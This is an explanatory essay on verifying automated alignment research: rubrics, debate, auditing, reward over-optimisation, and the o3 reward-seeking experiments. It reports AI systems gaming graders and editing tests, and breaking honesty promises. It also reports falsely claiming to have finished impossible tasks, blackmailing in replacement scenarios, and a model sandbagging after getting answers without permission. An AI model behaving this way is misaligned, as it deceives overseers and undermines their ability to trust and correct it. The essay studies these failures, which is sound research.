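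People can also plant mistakes deliberately. In his 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described an OpenAI project in which people inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. The altered version was almost certainly worse than the original, so nobody had to know how good the original was. Critics trained on these programs missed fewer of the inserted bugs. But when people used a critic to judge programs with naturally occurring bugs, their accuracy improved too little to rule out chance. Leike warned that it is hard to make planted flaws resemble natural ones.

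In another OpenAI experiment from the same talk, researchers trained models to write solutions that are easier to check. They trained one model to get a small verifier to accept correct solutions to school mathematics problems, and another to get it to accept wrong ones. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution also became faster and more accurate at judging the first model's work. This training also needed known answers.

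### Rubrics taken from published papers

Most research plans have no worked solution, but a published paper shows what one team decided to do. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read thousands of machine-learning papers and write, for each one, a research goal and a rubric of ten things that a good plan should include. One goal was to improve the instructions that tell AI models how to use software tools. Its rubric required, among other things, that the method try a wide range of uses and have a rule for when to stop revising.

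A second model wrote a plan from the goal alone. A frozen copy of that model graded the plan against the rubric and checked for general faults such as vagueness or poor justification. The grader had the same ability as the planner, but its task was easier because it had the rubric.

Goel and colleagues then recruited 25 machine-learning experts, who spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's in 70% of comparisons, and the average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. They found the trained model's plans more thorough but more complicated, and judged them more feasible in only 36.4% of comparisons. The grader had been poor at detecting wasted effort, so training did little to discourage plans that involved it.

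When three frontier models graded by majority vote, they agreed only weakly with the experts' consensus, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If both verdicts were equally common, this would be about 65% agreement. Scores this noisy can show that one model writes better plans on average, but they are unreliable for judging a single plan.

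The experts considered 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan, which suggests that the rubrics capture real standards of the field. It is much less certain that high-scoring plans would work, because nobody carried them out. A rubric taken from a paper also favours that paper's approach and could mark down a better one. If every published honesty test missed the same weakness, rubrics taken from the papers on those tests would miss it too.

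Leike's proposal to keep revising a rubric could fix the faults that people notice. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe systems that automatically update the criteria as the model improves. They warn that when the rubric and the model change together, the criteria can drift and errors can feed back into later training. For alignment research, rubrics seem best suited to checking that a plan includes known safeguards, such as a control group or a test on more than one model.

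### Citations as a measure of taste

Citations reflect the judgement of a whole research community, and they already exist for millions of papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to build about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and year, with one paper in each pair cited much more than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles, abstracts and publication dates.

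Their best model chose correctly in 82.7% of pairs, up from 69.7% before training. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, so frontier models may already have most of the skill. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the period its training covered, so memorised citation counts probably don't explain its performance. It also kept much of its improvement when both papers came from the same computer scientist.

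Tong and colleagues then used a smaller trained judge to reward another model for proposing follow-up research. Three frontier models chose that model's ideas over the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. Nobody tested the ideas by experiment, so this shows only that other language models preferred them.

Although the judge had learned only from citations, it could also predict which papers received higher review scores (88.5%) and more online attention (86.3%). Tong and colleagues interpret this as a general form of scientific judgement. A model that had learned what researchers find interesting would also be expected to make these predictions, but what interests researchers may have little to do with whether a result is true. A flawed honesty test could collect hundreds of citations because many teams used it, while the paper exposing the flaw collected very few. The judge could not have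 found such a flaw, because it saw only titles and abstracts.

Predicting citations may also be easier than judging safety research. In the *TASTE* experiment, most models did little better than chance at choosing the proposals that safety researchers preferred. Citations could help an automated researcher find topics that others will build on, but they are weak evidence of whether a model is safe to deploy.

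### Results that already exist

An experiment that somebody has already run provides a more objective check. Developers can describe the experiment to a model, ask for the probability of a particular result, and compare the forecast with what happened. One common way to score a forecast p is

loss = (p − r)²

where r is 1 if the result occurred and 0 if it did not. This rewards honest uncertainty. If a result has a 70% chance of occurring, a forecast of 70% has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has an expected loss of 0.30. Because the loss comes from a recorded measurement, a persuasive explanation cannot improve it.

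However, published experiments are a biased sample. Suppose 80% of papers that introduce a new method report that it beat the old one. A model that always forecasts 80% would then have an average loss of 0.16, lower than the 0.21 above, without using any information about the methods. Developers could reduce this problem by adding unpublished failures to the sample and measuring how much a model improves on that constant forecast.

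The experiment must also be new to the model. One option is to use research completed after its training cutoff, as Tong and colleagues did with papers from 2025. Goel and colleagues tested on preprints from August and September 2025, which came out after the models they studied. Such material doesn't stay new for long, because each generation of models trains on more recent text. A company could instead keep some of its own results out of the training data.

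Replication can check the claims a model makes about its own experiments. Other agents repeat the work, and the model earns a reward if they get the same result. But a model could earn the reward every time by making only obviously true claims, so developers would still need a way to reward interesting ones, such as a rubric or a human judge.

These checks could apply to much of empirical alignment research. A model could learn to predict whether a training method will reduce deception on a standard test, or whether a result from one model will hold for a larger one. Researchers can get many examples from past generations of models by showing a model the results from older systems and asking it to predict the behaviour of newer ones, which they have already measured. Safety teams face a similar question, but a forecast is only as informative as the test whose result it predicts. Some outcomes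 are also too dangerous to observe, such as whether an AI agent's actions would harm someone.

### One model auditing another

In automated auditing, one AI provokes a model in an invented scenario and another grades the result. Scenarios include a shopping assistant on the dark web and a shutdown that the model can avoid only by harming people. The score can guide work on known kinds of misconduct, because developers can change the training data, repeat the audit and see whether the misconduct has become rarer.

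In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports clear progress by this measure during 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, behaved much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, behaved better still. Anthropic also added examples and practice tasks aimed at one failure, in which an AI agent acts harmfully to pursue a goal or avoid replacement. The rate of this failure was essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

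Auditing relies on the grader recognising misconduct, and ultimately on people who can read the conversations and correct the grader. This works well for blackmail, which is obvious once someone reads the transcript, but less well for an agent that quietly exaggerates its research results. Redwood Research found that AI reviewers are much less likely to miss cheating when their instructions tell them to look for it and describe the kind of cheating. A grader can therefore search for known problems in far more conversations than a human team could read, but it may overlook a new kind of problem in a conversation it has read.

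### Tasks written from a specification

Several AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could turn such a document into its own alignment training. They gave Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, a specification adapted partly from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, along with a short list of subject areas and possible dangers.

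The model wrote pairs of dilemmas that differed in one important fact, such as whether an agent had permission to act. It also wrote a rubric for each dilemma, a good answer and some bad ones. It then checked its own work in three ways:

- The good answer had to satisfy the rubric, and the bad answers had to fail it.
- The rubric and the good answer had to agree with the specification.
- The model had to fail at least one rubric item when it attempted the pair, so that the tasks were not too easy.

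If a pair failed a check, the model revised it and tried again. This produced 14,274 training prompts. The model then trained on them, grading its own answers. The reward was the share of rubric items an answer met multiplied by the share of specification sections it followed, so an answer that met 8 of 10 items and followed 6 of 8 sections would earn 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues tested the trained model on Agentic Misalignment, in which an email agent facing replacement can resort to blackmail, leaking information or murder. Reinforcement learning reduced the average rate of such behaviour from 79.1% to 9.0%, and training on the model's own best answers reduced it to 3.8%. The training used only single questions and answers, so the improvement carried over to longer, agentic tasks. The model's general abilities changed little.

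Without the self-check and revision, the rate after reinforcement learning was 20.3% instead of 9.0%. The whole increase came from the blackmail scenario, where the rate rose from 26.7% to 61.0%, while leaking and murder stayed at or near zero. On another benchmark, which measures how far a model carries out harmful requests, the version without the self-check did slightly better, with a harm score of 14.4 against 14.9. The self-check therefore seems useful, but the evidence for a large effect comes mainly from one scenario.

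The method's standard of correctness is the written specification as the model understands it. If the model misreads a passage, it can write a task based on the misreading, approve the task and reward itself for the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training could reinforce flawed values in a specification, and that models may recognise alignment tests. The method can help produce a better-behaved research assistant, but it does not check whether the assistant's research is correct.

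### Debate

Debate is meant to help a judge assess work that is too hard to assess alone. One AI answers a question, a second argues that the answer is wrong, and the judge decides between them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a long change to a program. The second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value, and the two argue until the dispute depends on which version of a software library is in use. A person can check that without understanding the rest of the program.

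In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model on competition mathematics. A single Gemini model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker Gemini model acted as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution without seeing the correct answer. If six votes accepted the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

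The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with the judge alone. Training with the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers.

Debate also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued, whereas with the judge alone, accuracy fell once the solver had learned to exploit the judge. This stability matters because developers without correct answers to check against would not know when to stop training.

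The critic did not always help the judge find the truth. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. It learned to attack correct solutions even when instructed to confirm them, because attacking brought more reward. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly.

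Kenton and colleagues needed the correct answers to measure which versions of the method worked, although they did not use them as rewards. They found, for instance, that showing the judge two solutions at once worked less well than showing it one. A team using debate to train research judgement would have to choose between versions without a reliable score. Kenton and colleagues have not tested the method on fuzzy tasks.

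Other results suggest that success depends heavily on the participants. Kenton and colleagues report that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That paper also cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but success in every game fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

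*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helps people correct their mistakes but does not help weaker AI judges correct theirs. This is encouraging for human oversight, but less so for plans in which each generation of models judges the next. The paper also proposes using several judges, because a dishonest debater could exploit one judge's consistent errors. But judges trained on similar data might share those errors, which is the problem of correlated evidence that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

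A long argument can also contain an error that the honest debater cannot locate. Suppose a dishonest debater says that a large number is prime. Both sides can run a quick test showing that it is not, but the test does not reveal a factor. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without factoring the number, which may be practically impossible.

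Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate as a remedy. The prover breaks its argument into subclaims, and the estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. In the example, the estimator could give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. The prover cannot find a serious error in these estimates without finding the factor, so it gains very little.

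The main theorem says that an honest prover can win against any estimator, and that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover from winning on average without using vastly more computation than the prover. For training to produce correct answers, several assumptions must hold:

- The question breaks down into a small number of subclaims at each level and eventually into ones that a person can judge.
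- People judge those final subclaims correctly.
- An honest prover knows the answer to every subclaim that comes up.
- The argument is stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.
- Training reaches an equilibrium in which the prover chooses the best strategy, given how the estimator will respond.

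For example, if a conclusion is decided by a majority of a group of studies and two-thirds of them support it, ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any one of its ten subclaims fails has ρ = 10. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

The estimator can defeat a correct argument if the argument is unstable or the prover cannot answer its subclaims. This errs on the side of caution, but it could make the method reject sound research. Rewards can also become very small. With d levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), or 1/256 for ρ = 4 and three levels.

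Debate needs humans to judge correctly, and this matters most for alignment. Debate might narrow a dispute about an honesty test to one line of code, which an engineer could check. But the dispute might instead narrow to whether the result will hold for a more capable model, and the judge would still face the same hard question.

### Why hard fuzzy tasks have resisted these methods

Anthropic focused much of its 2025 scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that the team made little progress and does not really know why. Its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for do not benefit from reasoning.

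Suppose the task is to choose the better of two short essays, and the label is an expert's choice. If a model's first impression agrees with the expert as often as an hour of analysis would, a critic or a debate has nothing to add, so even an excellent oversight method could show no benefit on that task.

If the guess is right, the failure reflects the tasks available for testing the methods more than the methods themselves. Mathematics benefits from reasoning and has reliable labels, but it is crisp. Fuzzy tasks are easiest to label when people can judge them quickly, but extra reasoning may help least on those tasks. Deciding whether an honesty test will work on next year's model is fuzzy and probably benefits from long analysis, but nobody has reliable labels for it. Researchers could look for historical cases that required long analysis and that later experiments settled, though alignment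 research is young and may not have many. Without such cases, they cannot easily tell whether a method is ineffective or was only tested on tasks where it could not help.

| Verifier | What it checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Critic trained with worked solutions | Whether an attempt contains the kinds of error that known solutions reveal | Errors in problems that nobody has solved |
| Critic trained on planted flaws | Whether it can find faults that people inserted | Natural faults that look different |
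| Rubric taken from a paper | Whether a plan includes what an earlier team considered necessary | Better approaches, and mistakes common to the field |
| Citation comparison | Which paper attracts more citations | Whether the result is true |
| Prediction of known results | Whether a forecast matches a recorded measurement | Whether the measurement means what people think |
| Replication | Whether a result occurs again | Errors in the design of the experiment |
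| Automated auditing | Whether a model misbehaves in invented scenarios | Untried situations and misconduct the grader does not recognise |
| Self-checked tasks from a specification | Whether answers fit the model's own reading of the document | Misreadings and faults in the document |
| Debate | Which side convinces the judge | Errors that the critic cannot find or the judge cannot recognise |

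## What happens when a system is optimised against an imperfect check

Almost any substitute for a proof checker will accept some wrong outputs, and these make up a larger share of the accepted outputs as problems get harder. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct outputs and 2% of wrong ones. If 10% of a system's 10,000 attempts are correct, the verifier accepts 950 correct attempts and 180 wrong ones, so 84% of the accepted outputs are right. On a harder problem, where only 1% of attempts are correct, it accepts 95 correct attempts and 198 wrong ones, so only 32% are right. If 0.1% of attempts are correct, less than 5% of the accepted outputs are right.

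The verifier is equally accurate in all three cases. For 84% of accepted outputs to be correct when only 1% of attempts are, it would have to accept about 0.18% of wrong outputs instead of 2%. A sound proof checker accepts no invalid proofs, so every proof it accepts is valid even if the system succeeds only once in a million attempts. However, a valid proof can still be of a statement that nobody intended.

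### How training strengthens a blind spot

Training on accepted outputs makes this worse, because the wrong ones often have something in common. Suppose that in the first example, all 180 wrong programs that passed recognise the test inputs and print the expected results. Programs that do this always pass, and the other 8,820 wrong attempts never do. After each round of training, the system produces each kind of output in proportion to how often the verifier accepted it.

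| Rounds of training | Outputs the verifier accepts | Outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3% | 10% |
| 1 | 95.8% | 84% |
| 10 | 96.2% | 77% |
| 50 | 98.5% | 30% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 3% |

The first round removes the useless attempts, which is a large improvement. After that, the trick has a small advantage because the verifier always accepts it but rejects 5% of correct programs. The ratio of tricks to correct programs therefore grows by about 5% a round. A developer who looked only at the acceptance rate would see steady progress and keep training.

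Real training is more complicated, and a developer who read some of the programs would probably notice the trick. But experiments have found the same rise and fall. In the debate experiment on competition mathematics, for instance, accuracy fell once the solver learned to exploit a judge working alone.

### Reward over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score, the gold score, as the true quality. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90% of the comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

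They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the optimised system gives every answer the same probability as the original did, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score, R, closely followed

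best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

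Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the gain in gold score peaks at 1 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.75 with about 22,000. The proxy score keeps rising, because adding answers can raise the highest proxy score but never lower it.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it also correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

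Larger proxies and more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its original version, a common safeguard, did no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model.

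Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 4 points above the mean then has an expected true quality 2 points above the mean, so higher-scoring answers are still better on average. For quality to fall, the proxy must make another kind of error, such as one that gets larger on the unusual answers that optimisation favours.

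Later work found the same problem in methods that skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for answer length, an obvious thing for a model to exploit, did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

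Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their mathematical model, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence developers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The limit holds no matter how developers use the comparisons. Because the formula takes a minimum, a shortage of either data or optimisation limits the result. Once K passes roughly log(pM), more optimisation cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy.

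Because the maximum gain depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, extra data raises it slowly. With p = 1 and no limit on K, the maximum is 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ for a million, an increase of less than 40% from a thousand times as much data. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97–99% of the variation in their results.

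In both experiments, the proxy was trained on more accurate comparisons than alignment research would provide. The comparisons came from the same gold model that defined true quality, so they were correct apart from any random noise the researchers added. On a task that is hard to supervise, training on more human comparisons would make the proxy reproduce people's mistakes more exactly.

### When a model's own agreement is the reward

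A model can also train without any outside judge. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters answer each problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that gave it. If 20 of the 32 attempts gave 60 as the answer, for example, those 20 earned a reward whether or not 60 was right.

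This works at first because the most common answer is right more often than a typical attempt. The researchers trained the model separately on three sets of problems and tested it on other competitions. In all three cases, its best score was about twice its score before training. With two of the training sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the real answers.

The third set, DAPO, contained about 17,000 problems. Accuracy on the test competitions rose for 400 to 600 training steps, reaching about 75% of the final accuracy from training with real answers, and then collapsed. At the same time, the reward and the model's divergence from the original rose sharply. The model began responding to almost every problem with nearly random text followed by the same final answer. Longer training on one of the other sets also ended in collapse.

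Shafayat and colleagues point out that this behaviour maximises that reward. If every attempt at every problem gives 1 as its answer, the attempts all agree and earn full marks. Agreement was a useful proxy for correctness only while the model was still working through the problems. A panel of AI reviewers trained to agree about research proposals would have a similar incentive to give every proposal the same verdict.

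Developers can avoid the collapse by stopping training in time, but they need a small set of problems with known answers to tell when to stop. They can't tell from the reward, because it is highest just as the model fails.

### Effects on a model's wider behaviour

So far the damage has been to the task itself. Training can also spread traits that have nothing to do with the task but happen to occur in rewarded outputs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. In its simplest form,

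change in the share of outputs with a trait = covariance(trait, reward) / average reward

Suppose a verifier accepts half of a model's research reports, and confident language appears in 60% of the accepted reports and 40% of the rejected ones. Training the model to write like the accepted reports raises the share of confident reports from 50% to 60%, even though nobody meant to reward confidence. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that an equation for such changes tracked them closely in a small simulation. The equation also implies that a trait cannot spread if no output shows it, so training can reinforce a trick only after the model happens to produce it.

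Researchers worry most about models aiming at the reward itself. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that training a model on overt reward hacking also made it misbehave on prompts unlike those in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a model learning to treat the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, as a separate goal from doing the task.

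One partial remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. A model that edits a test after being told to pass it by any means is following instructions, so rewarding the edit doesn't train it to disobey. Højmark and colleagues note that this can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

They wanted to measure how much a model aims for the grader's approval, which they call reward-seeking. This is hard because a reward-seeker behaves the same as a model that does what its developers want whenever the grader rewards that. Asking the model to choose between the grader's approval and the developers' wishes doesn't work well, since it may recognise the question as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and sided with the user.

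The researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, therefore changed the model's beliefs by training two copies on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

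They did this with copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy kept its promise far more often than the early one when it believed the grader would reward honesty. A team that tested it only in that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. But its honesty depended mostly on what it thought the grader would reward, so the result would be weak evidence of how it behaves when it expects no grading or a different grader.

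The pattern was similar for harmless choices, such as whether to use double quotes in code. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. Its behaviour changed comparatively little during training when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

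These were not finished products, and safety training might have reduced the effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication, found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after RLVR. The replication was one person's course project, so it is weak evidence against the o3 result, but it suggests that training on checked answers doesn't always produce a reward-seeker. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce one.

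### Does more varied training help?

Dario Amodei's case for good generalisation depends on widening the set of training tasks, so that tricks suited to one kind of problem stop being useful. But Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, including seeking reward.

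An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to show how this could happen. Suppose a company can give a system 100,000 practice attempts, spread evenly over different kinds of task. If a trick works on only one kind, the system can practise it at most 10,000 times when there are 10 kinds, and at most 100 times when there are 1,000. The habit of working out what the grader will check is useful on every kind of task, so the system can practise it in all 100,000 attempts in both cases.

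In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start. This holds only if thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average, and skill at it carries over between tasks at least as well as other skills do. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and presents the result as a hypothesis to test on small models.

One reader objected that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. The same applies to rechecking a step or trying a simpler case first, the habits Amodei's argument depends on. Varied training may therefore strengthen both good general habits and reward-seeking, and a rising score would not show how much of each the model had learned.

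Developers usually remove a bad habit by adding tasks on which it fails. Højmark and colleagues mention an AI agent that was supposed to collect a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right, because the coin was always there. Putting the coin on the left in some levels exposes that mistake, but it doesn't expose a reward-seeker, which works out that the grader rewards collecting the coin and goes wherever the coin is. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that wider training alone will remove reward-seeking.

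A model that has learned across thousands of tasks to produce whatever its grader accepts could do the same in alignment research. If people grade the research, it would write what convinces them, whether or not it is correct. However, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that training will produce models with motives of this kind, because techniques such as inoculation prompting can let a well-intentioned model earn nearly as much reward.

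### Cheating on impossible tasks

An impossible task gives a direct measure of cheating. For example, if two of a program's tests contradict each other, no honest solution can pass both, so the share of correct attempts in the opening calculation is zero and every output the verifier accepts is wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues quote results from system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. The figures measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest. Both companies have since released newer models.

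Agents doing alignment research may often face tasks that are impossible with current methods, and nobody will have labelled them impossible. For example, an agent asked to test whether next year's model is honest should report failure if no method can yet do that. A model that has learned to produce something acceptable every time may instead deliver a test that looks convincing but doesn't work. When researchers ran the loop on an alignment problem, some agents did find ways to exploit their metric.

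Reading a model's reasoning catches only some of this behaviour. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two saved copies of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%, so they sometimes did this without mentioning it. Unusually high scores are not a reliable warning either. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which the model obtained the correct answers without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

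### Hidden tests, several metrics and retrained verifiers

Some remedies limit how much a system can gain from a flawed check. For example, a test set that the system never trains on can show when true quality has started to fall. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using known answers in this way to decide when to stop training.

A hidden test becomes less reliable each time developers use it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose they train 100 versions, each of which would get 70% of questions right in the long run, and compare them on 100 hidden questions. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best one will score about 81% by luck. With 10,000 questions, it would score about 71%, so a larger test reduces this error. But a larger test doesn't help if it has the same flaw as the original check. For example, a hidden set of honesty questions won't expose a model that behaves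 well whenever it recognises such a question.

Using several metrics at once helps if they fail on different outputs. Suppose an output is kept only when two verifiers like the one at the start both accept it. If their errors are independent, 0.04% of wrong outputs pass both, and on the problem where 1% of attempts are correct, about 96% of the accepted outputs are right. If both verifiers accept the same wrong outputs, 31% of the accepted outputs are right, which is slightly worse than with one verifier because the second also rejects some correct outputs.

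Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain outputs pessimistically, reduced over-optimisation. A simple pessimistic rule takes the lowest score, so an answer that three models score 9, 9 and 3 counts as a 3. This protects against an exploit that inflates two of the scores, but not against one that inflates all three. An exploit is more likely to inflate all three if the models were trained on the same data or on judgements from the same people.

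Developers can also retrain the verifier on the outputs that exploited it. In the example of the programs that recognise their test inputs, developers could label the trick as wrong after the first round and train the verifier to reject it, which would leave only correct programs. The system might then find another trick, and developers would have to repeat the process. The experiments on over-optimisation don't show how well this would work, because they used proxies that were trained once and then left fixed.

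Retraining the verifier, like revising a rubric, works only for exploits that someone recognises. If a wrong argument about a future model's honesty convinces reviewers, they will label it correct, and the retrained verifier will accept such arguments more reliably.

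## What happened when AI agents ran the loop on alignment problems

Anthropic researchers ran the loop on alignment problems twice in 2026. In both studies, Claude agents proposed training methods, tried them on other models and used an automatic score to decide what to try next. The agents' own weights stayed fixed, so all the improvement came from search, as it does in AlphaEvolve.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

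In April, Wen and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on weak-to-strong supervision. The teacher was an open model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. The student had to choose the better of two chatbot replies to a request. The agents tried to raise a score called performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 1 when the student recovers the whole gap.

Each agent had its own workspace and could read the others' findings and reuse their code. Each agent sent the student's predictions to a separate server, which held the correct answers, to get a score.

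Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The comparison favours the agents. At eight hours a day, the two people would have worked about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total. The people were also tuning known methods, so their score is a better measure of how well those methods work than of what people could have invented with as many attempts. Still, $18,000 is a small price for a method that nearly closes the gap, if it also works elsewhere.

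The agents did best with a little direction. Anthropic gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. In preliminary runs, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents left to plan their own work, because the sequence led them to start full training before they had run a small test of an idea.

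### One of the methods, step by step

Wen and colleagues explain five of the agents' methods, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93, though not the one that reached 0.97. A method that scored 0.78 corrects the teacher's labels by weighing them against the student's own opinion:

1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. Its answers give a probability that reply A is better.
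2. Estimate how often the teacher is right on examples of each kind, based on signs such as how confident the teacher is and whether the student's opinion changes with the wording.
3. Combine the two using Bayes' rule, which gives a new probability for each example.
4. Train the student on these probabilities instead of the teacher's labels.
5. Use the trained student's opinions to improve the estimates, and repeat.

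Suppose the student thinks there is an 80% chance that A is better, but the teacher chose B, and the teacher is right on 60% of examples like this one. The odds that A is better are

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 2.7

which is a probability of about 73%, so the new label favours A. If the teacher were right on 90% of such examples, the probability would be about 31%, and the label would favour B.

The method needs a student whose predictions are useful before training. If the untrained student gives A only a 52% chance, the first calculation comes to about 42%. That is close to the 40% that the teacher's label alone implies, so there is little correction.

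### How far the methods carried over

The agents searched only on the chat task. Wen and colleagues then applied two of the methods to new tasks, in which the student judged whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not the methods.

The method that had reached 0.97 on chat scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was still about twice the best human-tuned result. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much weaker for code.

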